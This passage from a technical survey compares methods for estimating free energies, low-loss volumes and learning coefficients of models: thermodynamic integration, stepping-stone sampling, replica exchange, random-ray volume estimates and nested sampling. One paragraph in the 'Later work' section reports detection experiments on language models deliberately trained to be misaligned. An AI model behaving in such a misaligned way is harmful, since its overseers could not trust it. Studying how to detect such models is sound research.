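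Because E(β) always decreases as β increases, the discretization error is easy to bound. Taking the value of E(β) at the left end of each interval gives an upper bound on the free energy, and taking it at the right end gives a lower bound. Friel and colleagues applied these bounds to a three-component mixture model of galaxy velocities, where the mean log-likelihood was about −430,000 at β = 0. With 200 adaptive rungs, they bounded the log evidence between −229.9 and −227.9. These bounds don't account for sampling error.

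### Stepping-stone sampling

Stepping-stone sampling, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2011, uses the same chains but avoids the integral. It writes Z(1) as a product of ratios between neighbouring rungs and estimates each ratio by an average at the lower one:

Z(β_(i+1))/Z(β_i) = mean of exp(−(β_(i+1) − β_i)nL_n), taken at β_i.

Apart from sampling error, this is exact on any ladder. Friel and colleagues compared the methods on a logistic regression that predicts diabetes in 532 Pima women, using 10,000 iterations per rung. Their reference value came from a run with 2,000 rungs. The table gives the average error in the log evidence over 100 runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

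| Rungs | Trapezium, fifth-power ladder | Corrected trapezium, adaptive ladder | Stepping stone, fifth-power ladder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | −3.68 (0.35) | 0.65 (0.25) | −0.02 (0.26) |
| 20 | −0.86 (0.23) | 0.04 (0.17) | 0.02 (0.18) |
| 50 | −0.14 (0.13) | −0.01 (0.10) | 0.00 (0.11) |
| 100 | 0.00 (0.10) | 0.02 (0.08) | 0.03 (0.10) |

Stepping-stone sampling is clearly more accurate on a short temperature ladder, but it was more sensitive to chains that hadn't converged. With 100 adaptive rungs, its average error was 0.10, which fell to 0.02 when the chains ran ten times as long. Friel and colleagues saw no sign of the problem when they inspected the shorter chains.

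When λ is large, the temperature ladder can't be very short. The average uses the same weights as the reweighted two-temperature estimator, so it loses almost all its effective draws when the rungs are far apart.

### The controlled thermodynamic integral

Oates, Papamarkou and Girolami (2014), in *The controlled thermodynamic integral for Bayesian model comparison*, reduce the sampling error instead. At each rung they add to the log-likelihood a function h whose mean is exactly zero, chosen so that its fluctuations cancel those of the log-likelihood. They build h from a polynomial P in the parameters and the gradient of the log density:

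h = −(1/2)[ΔP + ∇P·∇log p],

where ΔP is the sum of the second derivatives of P. Multiplying the bracket by p gives the divergence of p∇P, which integrates to zero if p decays fast enough. Langevin and Hamiltonian samplers already compute the gradient, so the only extra work is to fit the coefficients of P by regression on the draws.

In a linear regression with known noise, a quadratic P removes the sampling error. With 51 rungs, 1,000 iterations per rung and the corrected trapezium rule, the mean squared error was 0.021 for ordinary thermodynamic integration and 0.0000022 with the quadratic control. With the plain trapezium rule, the error with the control was still 0.012, all from discretization. On the Pima data, the control reduced the standard deviation of the log evidence ratio between two models from 0.73 to 0.044.

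It reduced the standard deviation only from 0.31 to 0.27 on the Goodwin oscillator, a model of gene regulation whose posterior has many separate peaks. *Neural Control Variates for Variance Reduction* (2018) replaces the polynomial with a neural network, which reduced the variance on the same model more than the other methods the paper tested.

Oates and colleagues expect the method to work best when the posterior is close to Gaussian, but it can also work well at a degenerate minimum, such as that of w⁴. Taking P proportional to w² makes h proportional to 1 − 4nβw⁴ − γw². Since h has mean zero, (1 − γw²)/4 has the same mean as the scaled loss nβw⁴. At nβ = 10,000 and γ = 1, its variance is about 300,000 times smaller than that of the scaled loss. The calculation works because w⁴ is homogeneous, meaning that rescaling w multiplies the loss by a fixed power of the scale.

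Fitting P is harder in a large network because a general quadratic in d parameters has d(d+3)/2 coefficients, or about half a million for a thousand parameters, and the regression needs more draws than coefficients. A single-coefficient P, such as P = a‖w − w0‖², would be feasible. The zero-mean property also requires draws from the exact target, which minibatch samplers don't provide.

### Replica exchange

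Running a whole ladder of chains offers another benefit, because the hot chains can help the cold ones explore. In replica exchange, also called exchange Monte Carlo or parallel tempering, all the chains run at once and sometimes propose to swap their current parameters. If chains at β_1 and β_2 have total losses E_1 and E_2, they swap with probability

min(1, exp((β_1 − β_2)(E_1 − E_2))).

The prior cancels out of this ratio. *Exchange Monte Carlo Method and Application to Spin Glass Simulations* restricts swaps to neighbouring temperatures because the acceptance probability falls exponentially with the difference in β.

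Swaps address the failure of corrected samplers where valleys cross. In the example K = w1²w2², the narrow arm at w2 = 1 is about 30 times wider at nβ = 10 than at nβ = 10,000, so a hot chain can take much larger steps along it. Swaps pass the hot chain's positions to the cold chains.

How closely the temperatures must be spaced depends on the learning coefficient. Nagata and Watanabe (2006), in *On Relation between Exchange Ratio and Kullback Divergence in Exchange Monte Carlo*, derived the asymptotic swap rate and related it to the symmetrized Kullback divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. Both follow from the Gamma(λ, 1) law for the scaled excess loss. With r = β_2/β_1 > 1, the divergence is λ(r − 1)²/r. The average swap rate is twice the probability that the hotter chain has the lower loss, and for r close to 1 it is approximately

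1 − (r − 1) Γ(λ + 1/2)/(√π Γ(λ)).

The swap acceptance rate depends on the temperatures only through their ratio, so a geometric ladder gives equal swap rates wherever the power law holds. For w⁴, neighbouring chains still accept 60% of swaps when their temperatures differ by a factor of ten. At λ = 100, they accept 50% when the ratio is 1.1 and about one in a million when it is 2. To keep the swap rate constant as λ grows, the gap in log β must shrink roughly as 1/√λ.

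Atchadé, Roberts and Rosenthal, in *Towards Optimal Scaling of Metropolis-Coupled Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, prove that a swap rate of about 0.234 is best under certain conditions. At λ = 100 this corresponds to r = 1.18, and covering a factor of 10,000 in β takes about 55 chains. *Sequential Exchange Monte Carlo* (2025) describes the amount of tuning that replica exchange needs as a drawback.

*Experimental Analysis of Exchange Ratio in Exchange Monte Carlo Method* compares the theoretical swap rate with measured rates and proposes using this comparison to test convergence. When λ is unknown, one could solve for the λ that matches the measured swap rate and compare it with the mean-loss estimate from the same chains. Disagreement would mean that the chains haven't converged or that the power law doesn't hold at those temperatures.

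The draws from a replica-exchange run also give the free energy directly. *Efficient NMR measurement and data analysis supported by the Bayesian inference* (2023) computes it for magnetic-resonance data from a metallic compound, using a product of ratios between temperatures, as in stepping-stone sampling.

### Getting λ back from free energies

To recover λ, first subtract the anchor's contribution:

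G(β) = −log Z(β) − nβL_n(w0) ≈ λ log(nβ) − (m − 1) log log(nβ) + constant.

When m = 1, the slope of G against log β is λ. For w⁴ with γ = 1, G is 2.056 at nβ = 1,000 and 2.628 at nβ = 10,000. Dividing the difference by log 10 gives a slope of 0.248, slightly below λ = 1/4 because of the pull towards the anchor.

But this regression adds little information to the mean-loss estimator. The slope of G at each β is the mean-loss estimate β(E(β) − nL_n(w0)), so the slope between two temperatures is the average of these estimates over log β and depends on the anchor's loss in the same way. If λ = 100 and each of the 55 chains in the earlier ladder provides 100 independent draws, the slope has a standard error of about 0.14, the same as the mean-loss estimate from 5,500 draws at one temperature.

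The relation suggests integrating β(E(β) − nL_n(w0)) against log β. This quantity is nearly constant where the power law holds, so the trapezium rule is almost exact there. Applying the rule to E(β) against β on the same ladder would overestimate the free energy by about 4. The logarithmic version can't start at β = 0, so it still needs ordinary rungs or stepping stones for the first stretch.

When the multiplicity m is greater than 1, the free energy is no longer linear in log(nβ). With m = 2 the slope is about λ − 1/log(nβ), and for K = u²v² it averages about 0.41 between nβ = 10³ and 10⁵, instead of λ = 0.5. In principle, one could estimate m by fitting the log log(nβ) term too, but over this range that term departs from a straight line in log(nβ) by at most about 0.03, so the free energies would need to be more accurate than that.

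Another option is to compare free energies across sample sizes. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) states that at β = 1 the same expansion holds up to a bounded random term, with w0 now the true parameter. Doubling the dataset should then raise the free energy minus nL_n(w0) by about λ log 2, but the random term makes this measurement noisy. In a regular model with λ = 100, the expected rise is 69 and its standard deviation is 10, even if the larger dataset contains the smaller one.

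Watanabe shows that one extra example increases the free energy, averaged over datasets, by the expected prediction error on that example plus the entropy of the data distribution. The λ log n term therefore corresponds to an expected error of about λ/n.

### Against a single temperature

The widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) approximates the free energy by the mean total loss at β = 1/log n. *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* compares it with power posteriors. In theory, for a normal model with one unknown mean, sampling at the exact β where the mean loss equals the free energy would have a lower variance than sampling along the whole power-posterior path, if that β were known. At n = 10,000, the variance could be lower by orders of magnitude.

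For the pine data, however, 1/log n is 0.27, while the exact value is about 0.19. The table gives average log evidence over 20 runs for the first of two models on each dataset. The reference values are exact for the pine data. For the Pima data, they come from the 2,000-rung run under the wide prior and a Laplace (Gaussian) approximation under the narrow prior.

| Data and prior | Reference | Power posteriors | WBIC |
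| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pine, original prior | −310.13 | not given | −308.34 |
| Pine, "unit information" prior | −327.23 | −327.23 | −331.04 |
| Pima, wide prior | −257.23 | −260.91 | −251.49 |
| Pima, "unit information" prior | −244.34 | −244.34 | −244.34 |

Multiplying a wide prior's variance by 100 raises the free energy by 2.3 per parameter but hardly changes the mean loss at inverse temperature 1/log n, which WBIC uses as its estimate. WBIC therefore overestimates the evidence when the prior is vague. It also tended to overestimate the evidence, compared with a power posterior estimate using 40 temperatures, in the one test on a singular model, a mixture of three normal distributions with 50 or 1,000 observations.

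The power-posterior method did poorly with the wide prior, probably because of the ladder. Its error of −3.68 equals the error Friel and colleagues found with ten rungs, and the errors also match for the second model. The run took 11 times as long as WBIC. Stepping stones could have removed nearly all of the error with the same number of rungs.

The perfect agreement in the last row is weaker evidence for WBIC than it looks. A unit information prior should carry about as much information as one observation. The Pima prior, as printed, has a variance at least 2,000 times smaller than the data alone would give, so the data barely move the parameters and the mean loss is almost the same at every temperature. The pine prior, as printed, has a similar problem, because its precision for the intercept is 84 times that of the entire dataset.

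### Neural networks

Applications to neural networks are rare and mostly small. A Japanese paper on mixtures of experts, *レプリカ交換モンテカルロ法を用いたMixture of Expertsモデルにおけるベイズ推論*, used replica exchange on a normalized Gaussian network, a model that blends several simple predictors. It examined the singular structure of the posterior and the behaviour of model selection in simulations. *Simultaneous Estimation of Noise Variance and Number of Peaks in Bayesian Spectral Deconvolution* fits a spectrum with a sum of peaks, which is a small radial basis function network when the peaks are symmetric. Neither paper estimates a local coefficient around the trained parameters of a deep network. Thermodynamic integration would also be a natural check on direct volume estimates such as those of Scherlis and Belrose.

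Part of the difficulty is at the hot end of the ladder, β = 0, where the chain samples the Gaussian around the anchor and a typical point is √(d/γ) away from it. With a million parameters and γ = 1, this distance is 1,000, and the network there may be nothing like the trained one. Estimating λ alone avoids the problem because it needs only the temperatures at which the power law holds, but estimating the absolute volume requires the whole path.

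Estimating losses on minibatches makes the swaps noisy. *Non-convex Learning via Replica Exchange Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (2020) combines replica exchange with stochastic gradients and has to account for noise in both the swap rate and the gradients. The swap noise can be large. For a well-specified model with a million examples, λ = 100, β = 1/log n and r = 1.1, estimating both chains' losses on the same batch of 500 gives an error of about 24 in the logarithm of the swap ratio, while the true value typically varies by less than 2. Computing the full-data loss for each proposed swap removes this noise and requires no gradients.

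## Measuring low-loss volume along random directions

Thermodynamic integration needs chains at several temperatures to find an absolute volume. A more direct way is to start at the anchor, move outwards in a random direction until the loss exceeds the tolerance, and compute the volume from the distances found in many directions. This method uses no chain, so it has no step size or burn-in. Scherlis and Belrose usually use only 100 directions, each of which takes a series of forward passes but no gradients. The result is V(ε), including the constant c, at whatever tolerance the user chooses. Repeating the measurement at several tolerances should also give the exponent λ.

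### The star-shaped neighbourhood

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, introduced the estimator to test an explanation of why trained networks generalize: minima that generalize well may occupy far more volume, so an optimizer is more likely to find them. They defined a basin as the parameters near a minimum whose loss is below 0.1, and measured the distance r(u) from the minimum to the edge of the basin in 3,000 random directions u. In d dimensions, the volume is

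V = ω_d × mean of r(u)^d,

where ω_d is the volume of the unit ball. The power d appears because a thin cone of length r has a volume proportional to r^d.

Scherlis and Belrose point out that this formula gives the volume of a star domain, the set of points that a straight line from the anchor can reach without leaving the low-loss region. It excludes low-loss parameters behind a ridge or around a bend. Scherlis and Belrose find r(u) by binary search, which assumes that the cost crosses the tolerance only once along the line. If it crosses several times, the search can return a later crossing and overestimate the radius.

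They also replace the training loss with the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the anchor's output probabilities and those of the perturbed network. This divergence is zero at the anchor, so the anchor is a global minimum at every stage of training, and the method doesn't need to pull the perturbed network back toward it.

### Why nearly every estimate is too small

The average of r^d is an unbiased estimate of the volume, but in high dimension it almost always comes out far too small. For example, an ellipsoid with 1,000 axes, half of radius 1 and half of radius 10, has the same volume as a ball whose radius is the geometric mean, √10 ≈ 3.16. A random direction spreads its length almost evenly over the axes, so 1/r² is close to the plain average of 1/R² over the axis radii R. That average is 0.505, which gives r ≈ 1.41. A typical direction therefore underestimates the volume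 by a factor of about 10^352, the ratio of the two radii raised to the thousandth power.

Rare directions with very large values of r^d account for the difference. Most of the volume lies along directions that have about 99% of their squared length on the wide axes, and fewer than one random direction in 10^300 meets that condition. Sampling more directions therefore hardly helps. Single-direction estimates in this example have a standard deviation of about 10 orders of magnitude, so the largest of 100 estimates is still more than 300 orders of magnitude too low.

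The spread of the samples is a poor measure of the error. Scherlis and Belrose's formula for the variance of the log estimate contains an extra factor of d. Without that factor, the standard deviation grows only like √d for a smooth range of curvatures, while the error grows like d. In their experiments, the samples varied over thousands or millions of orders of magnitude, which suggests that a few curvatures are far larger than the rest.

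Underestimation can also reverse which of two volumes appears larger. A ball of radius 2 in the same 1,000 dimensions is smaller than the ellipsoid by a factor of 10^199, but typical estimates would make it appear larger by a factor of 10^153. The estimate depends mostly on the average curvature, whereas the true volume depends on the product of the curvatures.

Large overestimates, by contrast, are extremely unlikely. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds its mean by a factor of 10^m with probability at most 10^(−m). So if two unbiased versions of the estimator give results that differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude, the larger is almost certainly closer to the true value. The estimator can therefore be tuned by trying several settings and keeping the largest estimate.

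### Choosing better directions

Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by importance sampling, which here means choosing flat directions more often and correcting for the choice. They draw a unit vector u, multiply it by a preconditioner P to get v = Pu, and measure the radius r along v/‖v‖. The volume estimate is then

ω_d × mean of (r/‖v‖)^d.

P is a positive-definite matrix with determinant 1, so the linear change of coordinates it defines preserves volume. The procedure amounts to making this change and then applying the original estimator. In the example, the best P shrinks the narrow axes by a factor of √10 and stretches the wide ones by the same factor. The ellipsoid becomes a ball of radius √10 in the new coordinates, so every direction gives the exact volume.

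For a quadratic loss, the ideal P is proportional to H^(−1/2), where H is the Hessian. Using only the diagonal of H takes less computation and gives a diagonal P with entries proportional to 1/(√|H_ii| + a), where the constant a prevents division by zero. For large networks, Scherlis and Belrose replace H_ii with the running average of squared gradients that the optimizer Adam already keeps. RMSProp-SGLD uses the same statistic to set its step sizes.

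Another difficulty is that the true volume is often infinite. Scherlis and Belrose found that several pixels are never used in their set of handwritten digits, so the weights on those pixels can take any value without changing the loss. The unweighted estimator would still return a finite number, because a random direction almost never changes only those weights.

They therefore weight each point by its probability density ρ under the Gaussian distribution that initialized the network. Each direction then contributes

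(1/‖v‖^d) ∫ ρ(w0 + t v/‖v‖) t^(d−1) dt,

with t running from 0 to r. The integrand has a very sharp peak when d is large, so they expand its logarithm to second order and integrate the resulting Gaussian. Multiplied by the surface area of the unit sphere, the average is the probability that a random initialization would land in the neighbourhood. Minus its base-2 logarithm can be read as the number of bits needed to specify the network's behaviour. Like the Gaussian factor in the tempered posterior, this weighting changes c but not λ.

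### Results on three networks

The smallest test used a network of 4,810 parameters trained on handwritten digits. Scherlis and Belrose evaluated the cost function on 773 images, with 3,000 directions for each preconditioner. They chose the constant a that gave the largest estimate.

| Preconditioner | Best a | Estimated volume |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | Small |
| Full Hessian | 0.1 | About the same as with none |
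| Adam's average gradient | 0.001 | In between |
| Diagonal of the Hessian | 0.01 | Much larger |
| HesScale, a fast approximation to the diagonal | 0.01 | About the same as with the diagonal |
| Adam's average squared gradient | 0.001 | About the same as with the diagonal |

The poor result for the full Hessian surprised them. They suggest that the flattest directions at the anchor may be slightly misaligned with the longest directions of the neighbourhood, but this doesn't explain why the diagonal does so much better. The constant a explains part of the result. At a = 0.1, all eigenvalues below 0.01 get weights within a factor of two of each other, so if most eigenvalues are that small, the preconditioner has little effect. It remains unclear why smaller values of a gave even lower estimates.

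The second network was a ConvNeXt image classifier with 3.4 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. Scherlis and Belrose compared it with a "poisoned" version, trained to fit the same data while doing badly on a separate set of images. The poisoned network had the smaller volume, with or without the preconditioner. For much of training, however, it had the larger volume, and it fell below the normal network only at around 30,000 steps. At about the same time, the loss on ordinary held-out images diverged strongly from the loss on the images used for poisoning. Huang and colleagues had also found that bad minima had smaller volumes than good ones, by at least 10,000 orders of magnitude, in networks trained on photographs of house numbers. Their comparison used no preconditioner, so it was more vulnerable to the kind of reversal in the ellipsoid example.

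The largest model was Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that a random initialization would match its predictions to within 0.01 nats with a probability of about 1 in 10^(3.6×10^8). They measured this difference on 20 text sequences, or 10,926 tokens. The preconditioner raised the estimates by several standard deviations, more than extra random directions could feasibly have done.

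The estimated probability for Pythia is probably still too low. It corresponds to about 39 bits per parameter, whereas a single-precision number takes only 32 bits to store. Trained weights far out in the tails of the initialization distribution could explain some of the excess, but underestimation is also a likely cause.

The estimated volume dropped rapidly early in Pythia's training, then fell smoothly and roughly exponentially. The preconditioned estimates were somewhat larger throughout but followed a parallel trend.

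### The slope of d/2

The exponent λ should be the slope of log V against log ε. For Pythia, Scherlis and Belrose found a slope consistent with d/2, the value for a loss that rises quadratically in every direction. The ConvNeXt gave a similar result for tolerances between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² nats. However, SGLD estimates of the coefficient for neural networks are much smaller.

Scherlis and Belrose suspect that this slope, which a purely quadratic cost would produce, is an artifact of the estimator. With few samples, the estimator hardly responds to very flat directions unless the preconditioner corrects for them, so the whole cost looks quadratic if the steeper directions are close to quadratic.

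Counting rules out the first explanation, because the ConvNeXt's loss can't be quadratic in every direction. The loss depends on the probabilities of ten classes for 1,024 images, or 9,216 independent numbers, so the Hessian has at most 9,216 nonzero eigenvalues. If all these outputs respond independently to the parameters, λ is 4,608. Even if they don't, the loss rises no faster than a fourth power in the remaining directions, which limits λ to about 850,000, half of the measured d/2. Pythia's loss can't be quadratic in every direction either. At least 39,000 of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary don't occur in the evaluation text, so their input embeddings, about 10 million parameters, have no effect on the loss.

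The artifact can be derived from weak assumptions about the cost, using an argument that Scherlis and Belrose don't give but that sharpens theirs. Along a fixed direction u, the cost is (r²/2)uᵀHu plus higher-order terms. Unless H is zero, uᵀHu is positive for almost every u, so r(u) is proportional to √ε at small tolerances. The average of r^d over finitely many directions is then proportional to ε^(d/2), whatever the value of λ.

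The simplest example is the cost K = w1² on a disc of radius 1 in two dimensions, with the anchor at the centre. The low-loss region is a strip of width 2√ε and length about 2, so its area is about 4√ε and λ = 1/2. A ray at angle θ to the w1 axis leaves the strip at r = √ε/|cos θ|, unless it reaches the edge of the disc first. Once ε is small enough that none of the sampled rays reaches the edge, the estimated area is

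πε × mean of 1/cos²θ.

The slope is now d/2 = 1 instead of 1/2. The missing area lies close to the flat axis. Half of the strip's area lies on rays that reach the edge of the disc, but these make up only a fraction (2/π)√ε of all rays. At ε = 10⁻⁶ that is about one ray in 1,570, so a sample of 100 has a 6% chance of including one.

Using more rays extends the correct behaviour to smaller tolerances but doesn't change the eventual slope. In higher dimensions, sampling enough rays quickly becomes infeasible. If a loss has q quadratic directions and is flat in the rest, the fraction of rays that reach the edge falls like ε^(q/2), so the number of rays needed grows like ε^(−q/2) = ε^(−λ).

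A fixed preconditioner has the same limitation, because it only replaces one finite set of rays with another. To recover the right slope, the preconditioner has to change with the tolerance. In the strip example, the ideal P stretches the flat axis relative to the steep one by a factor of 1/√ε, and the Hessian formula does this if a is proportional to √ε. Scherlis and Belrose saw a related effect at large tolerances, where the Adam preconditioner began to fail on Pythia at 10 nats and above. Raising a partly fixed the problem.

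The star domain can change the exponent even with infinitely many rays. For example, K = (w2 − w1²)² bends the strip into a parabola. This is a smooth change of coordinates, so λ is still 1/2. But a straight line from the origin leaves the curved valley within a distance of order ε^(1/4), so the volume of the star domain scales as ε^(3/4), giving an exponent of 3/4. A finite set of rays again gives 1.

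In all these cases the slope is too high. With a finite set of rays, the estimate is d divided by the power at which the loss starts to rise. This is an upper bound on λ, and it is sometimes exact. For example, K = w1²w2² rises as a fourth power along almost every ray from the origin, so the bound is 2/4, which is the correct λ, although the rays miss the logarithm. At a minimum where even one curvature is positive, the bound is d/2, which is known from the parameter count alone.

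### Later work

Scherlis and Belrose's research group, EleutherAI, followed up on the method in 2025 with mostly negative results. One set of experiments varied the depth, weight scale and activation function of randomly initialized networks. The group expected deeper networks and larger weights to produce more complex functions and so smaller volumes, but the estimates didn't show this. During training on modular addition, ReLU and GELU networks had similar volumes, yet more of the GELU networks learned to generalize.

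In another set of experiments, EleutherAI tested local volume as a way to detect unusual behaviour, using a benchmark of language models deliberately trained to be misaligned. Adding noise to activations had already proved effective at telling these models from aligned ones. Noise in the weights, which is what local volume measures, changed the misaligned models slightly less on average, and the volume estimates separated the two groups poorly. A detector that treated small-volume data points as anomalies scored 0.380, where 0.5 is chance, while one based on activations scored 0.762. EleutherAI doesn't plan to pursue this research further. The experiments relied on an estimator that barely responds to flat directions, so they don't show whether an accurate volume estimate would have done better.

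Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, are more optimistic about comparisons between minima. They used Huang and colleagues' estimator with 500 directions, which took 50,000 forward passes over the dataset per volume. The absolute estimates almost always grew as they added directions, so they compared only relative sizes. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, minima from poisoned datasets again had smaller volumes. When they measured volumes using the loss on a small dataset, networks trained on that dataset had larger volumes than networks trained on more data, but generalized much worse. A large volume is therefore not a reliable sign of good generalization when the amount of training data differs.

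Fan and colleagues found the same trends with only 50 directions, and they argue that the differences between minima are larger than the numerical errors. But in the ellipsoid example, going from 50 to 500 directions would recover only about 7 of the 352 missing orders of magnitude, so getting the same ranking with both is weak evidence that the ranking is correct. Unlike λ, volume also depends on how one scales the parameters. Fan and colleagues reduce this dependence by scaling their random directions by the size of the weights in each layer.

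Bae and Jeong (2026) observe in *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks* that uniform sampling at a fixed distance from the anchor can miss most of the relevant low-loss parameters. They search for the rare directions with adaptive sequential Monte Carlo, which moves a population of samples through a series of increasingly selective distributions. At each distance, they estimate the average of exp(−100 × loss) over all directions, where the loss includes a small penalty on large weights. This average includes low-loss points that a straight line from the anchor can't reach without leaving the low-loss region. Integrating these averages over distance, each weighted by the area of its sphere, would give the normalizing constant Z of a tempered posterior with nβ = 100.

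Bae and Jeong applied the method to networks of about 2,500 parameters. The low-loss volume shrank more when nearby training examples more often had different labels, and most of the extra shrinkage occurred close to the anchor. They conclude that no single local measure of flatness can summarize such a neighbourhood. The search loses much of the simplicity of random rays because its accuracy depends on how well the population explores each sphere.

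## Nested sampling and the density of states

Random rays miss most of the low-loss volume because almost none of them point along the flat directions. Nested sampling instead spreads a population of points evenly through the low-loss region and tracks how the region shrinks as the tolerance falls. It steps through loss levels, so it doesn't require choosing a temperature. One run gives the volume V(ε) at every tolerance down to the lowest one reached, and we can calculate the free energy at every temperature from these volumes.

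### How a run works

John Skilling published nested sampling in 2006 as a way to compute the evidence for Bayesian models. Let φ be a normalized prior and X the fraction of its probability that lies below a given loss threshold. A run has four steps:

1. Draw K live points from φ. At this stage X = 1.
2. Find the live point with the highest loss, record that loss as the new threshold, and remove the point.
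3. Replace it with a fresh draw from φ restricted to parameters below the threshold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the remaining volume is too small to matter.

The live points are spread evenly over the current volume, so the fraction of it that survives a step is distributed like the largest of K uniform random numbers. Pártay, Bartók and Csányi (2012), in *Nested sampling for materials*, write this fraction as U^(1/K), where U is uniform between 0 and 1. Its mean is K/(K+1), so X is about (K/(K+1))^i after i steps. These ratios follow from K alone. The run only has to measure the loss L_i at which each volume X_i occurs. The normalizing constant is then

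Z(β) ≈ Σ exp(−βnL_i)(X_(i−1) − X_i).

Since β appears only in the weights, the same recorded points give Z at any temperature.

For K = w⁴ with a standard normal prior and nβ = 10,000, Z is 0.072. The unexplored region can't contribute more to Z than its prior volume X, so a run with 100 live points can stop after about 720 steps, when X has fallen to 1% of Z. The main error comes from estimating the volumes. After i steps, log X has a standard deviation of √i/100. The run reaches the losses that dominate Z after about 240 steps, so the error in log Z is about 0.15.

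Pártay and colleagues argue that nested sampling has its greatest advantage over annealing at a first-order phase transition, where a small change in temperature moves the distribution to a very different region. Distributions on the two sides of the transition barely overlap, which makes their volume ratio very hard to estimate. Nested sampling fixes the volume ratio between successive regions in advance, so they always overlap.

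### The learning coefficient from the thresholds

Suppose the run has reached tolerances where V is proportional to ε^λ. If a step multiplies the volume by U^(1/K), it multiplies the excess-loss threshold by U^(1/(Kλ)). Since −log U is exponentially distributed with mean 1, the log ratios of successive thresholds, log(ε_(i−1)/ε_i), are independent exponential variables with rate Kλ. Over N steps they add up to log(ε_0/ε_N), whose mean is N/(Kλ). This gives

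estimate = N/(K log(ε_0/ε_N)),

with a relative error of about 1/√N. For w⁴ and K = 100, each step lowers the threshold by about 4%. Going from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ takes about 230 steps and gives λ to within 6.6%.

The prior can be uniform on a small ball around the anchor. This matches the definition of the LLC exactly, unlike a Gaussian pull toward the anchor. The estimator still needs the anchor's loss, and an error of δ in that loss changes the result by a fraction of roughly δ/ε.

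One run also gives the slope of log V against log ε at many tolerances, which helps to detect a multiplicity above one. For K = u²v², the slope rises from 0.41 at ε = 10⁻⁴ to 0.45 at ε = 10⁻⁸, still below its limit of λ = 0.5. A few thousand steps around each tolerance would be enough to distinguish these two slopes.

No one appears to have published a nested-sampling estimate of a learning coefficient. The closest work is a cosmology paper, *Quantifying dimensionality* (2019), which uses runs with 1,000 live points to compute a "Bayesian model dimensionality" equal to twice the posterior variance of the log-likelihood. That posterior variance is the variance estimator at β = 1. Reweighting the recorded points to β = 1/log n, where the estimator converges to λ, would require no new sampling.

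A first test on two-parameter models would take little compute. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* gives an algorithm that finds the exact coefficient of any polynomial in two variables with rational coefficients. Its examples include two-parameter models of enzyme kinetics and tumour growth. In two dimensions, one can draw points from the prior and discard those above the threshold, so one could check the estimator without the difficulty of sampling in high dimension.

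### The length of the descent

Lowering the excess loss by a factor of ten takes Kλ log 10 steps, or about 2.3Kλ. With K = 100 and λ = 1,000,000, that is 230 million steps, each of which needs a new draw. A full descent from a broad prior takes longer. If the data narrow each of a million parameters to a hundredth of its prior width, log X falls by 4.6 million, which takes 460 million steps.

Starting at the anchor w0 avoids most of this. One picks a small tolerance ε_0, runs chains from w0 that stay within it, and uses their endpoints as the first live points. This method can estimate λ but not the absolute volume. The descent can then be short, because 10,000 steps give λ to within 1% regardless of its size.

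Estimating λ at a single tolerance requires no descent. The excess losses of uniform draws below a threshold ε are distributed as εU^(1/λ), so N such draws also estimate λ with a relative error of 1/√N. The mean-loss estimator reaches the same precision with N/λ independent draws. Nested sampling is therefore more useful for computing the free energy and the full volume curve than for estimating λ alone.

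### Why fresh draws are hard

Drawing from the prior until a point falls below the threshold takes 1/X attempts on average, which soon becomes impractical. The usual alternative is to copy a surviving live point and move the copy by a random walk, accepting any step that stays below the threshold. Martiniani, Stevenson and colleagues (2014) describe this method in *Superposition Enhanced Nested Sampling* and note that it takes up the vast majority of the computation in most systems.

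The walk is slow because nearly all the volume lies just below the threshold. The excess loss of a uniform draw is typically only ε/λ below ε, and a random step in high dimension usually raises the loss. Suppose the loss is quadratic with curvature h in 2λ directions. A step of variance s² in each direction raises the loss by λhs² on average, so s² can be at most about ε/(λ²h). The region's variance in each direction is about ε/(λh), which is λ times larger. A walk therefore needs about λ steps to become nearly independent of its starting point, and more if the curvatures differ. At λ = 1,000,000 and K = 100, lowering the excess loss tenfold would take about 2 × 10¹⁴ evaluations of the loss.

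The gradient of the log density can't guide the sampler as it does in Langevin sampling. The target density is flat (or follows the prior) inside the region and drops to zero at its edge, so this gradient contains no information about the region's shape. A sampler can instead move in straight lines and use the loss gradient to reflect off the edge, but *Neural Transport Nested Sampling* (Yallup and Handley, 2026) describes such reflective methods as difficult to scale robustly.

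Minibatches are also unsuitable for testing the threshold. For a well-specified model with a million examples and λ = 100, the excess loss typical of β = 1/log n is 0.0014. Estimating this excess from 500 examples gives an error of about 0.0024, which is larger than the excess. The relevant difference near the threshold, ε/λ, is a hundred times smaller than the excess. Each proposed step therefore needs the full-data loss.

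Martiniani and colleagues also point out that once the threshold drops below the barrier around a basin, a walk can no longer enter the basin, so the run misses it if it contains no live point by then. This matters less for a local coefficient than in physics, because a basin behind a barrier usually isn't part of the anchor's neighbourhood. Valleys that cross remain a problem, because the region below the threshold then has long, thin arms that a walk explores slowly.

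Their remedy uses minima that an optimizer has already found. In the exact version, the sampler proposes points drawn uniformly from a quadratic approximation to each basin. In the approximate version, it sometimes starts a walk at a known minimum. The exact version suits atomic clusters, but its basin volumes grow as the excess energy to the power κ/2, where κ is the number of vibrational directions. It therefore assumes the regular value of λ, and the formula diverges when a curvature is zero. Starting walks at the anchor carries over more easily, but a walk that is too short stays too close to the anchor, where losses are too low. The thresholds then fall too fast, and the estimate of λ is too small.

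Results from physics suggest how the total computation grows with system size. Pártay and colleagues needed 5.3 × 10⁸ steps for 32 hard spheres and 8 × 10¹⁰ for 128. That is about 150 times as many steps for four times as many particles, partly because the larger runs used more live points and longer walks.

### Learning how to move

Yallup and Handley's sampler, published in September 2026, learns the shape of the region from the live points. It trains a neural network to predict the velocities that would carry Gaussian noise to the live points, a technique called flow matching. The predicted velocity v(w) then replaces the gradient in a Langevin proposal with step size η:

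w' = w + ηv(w) + √(2η) ξ.

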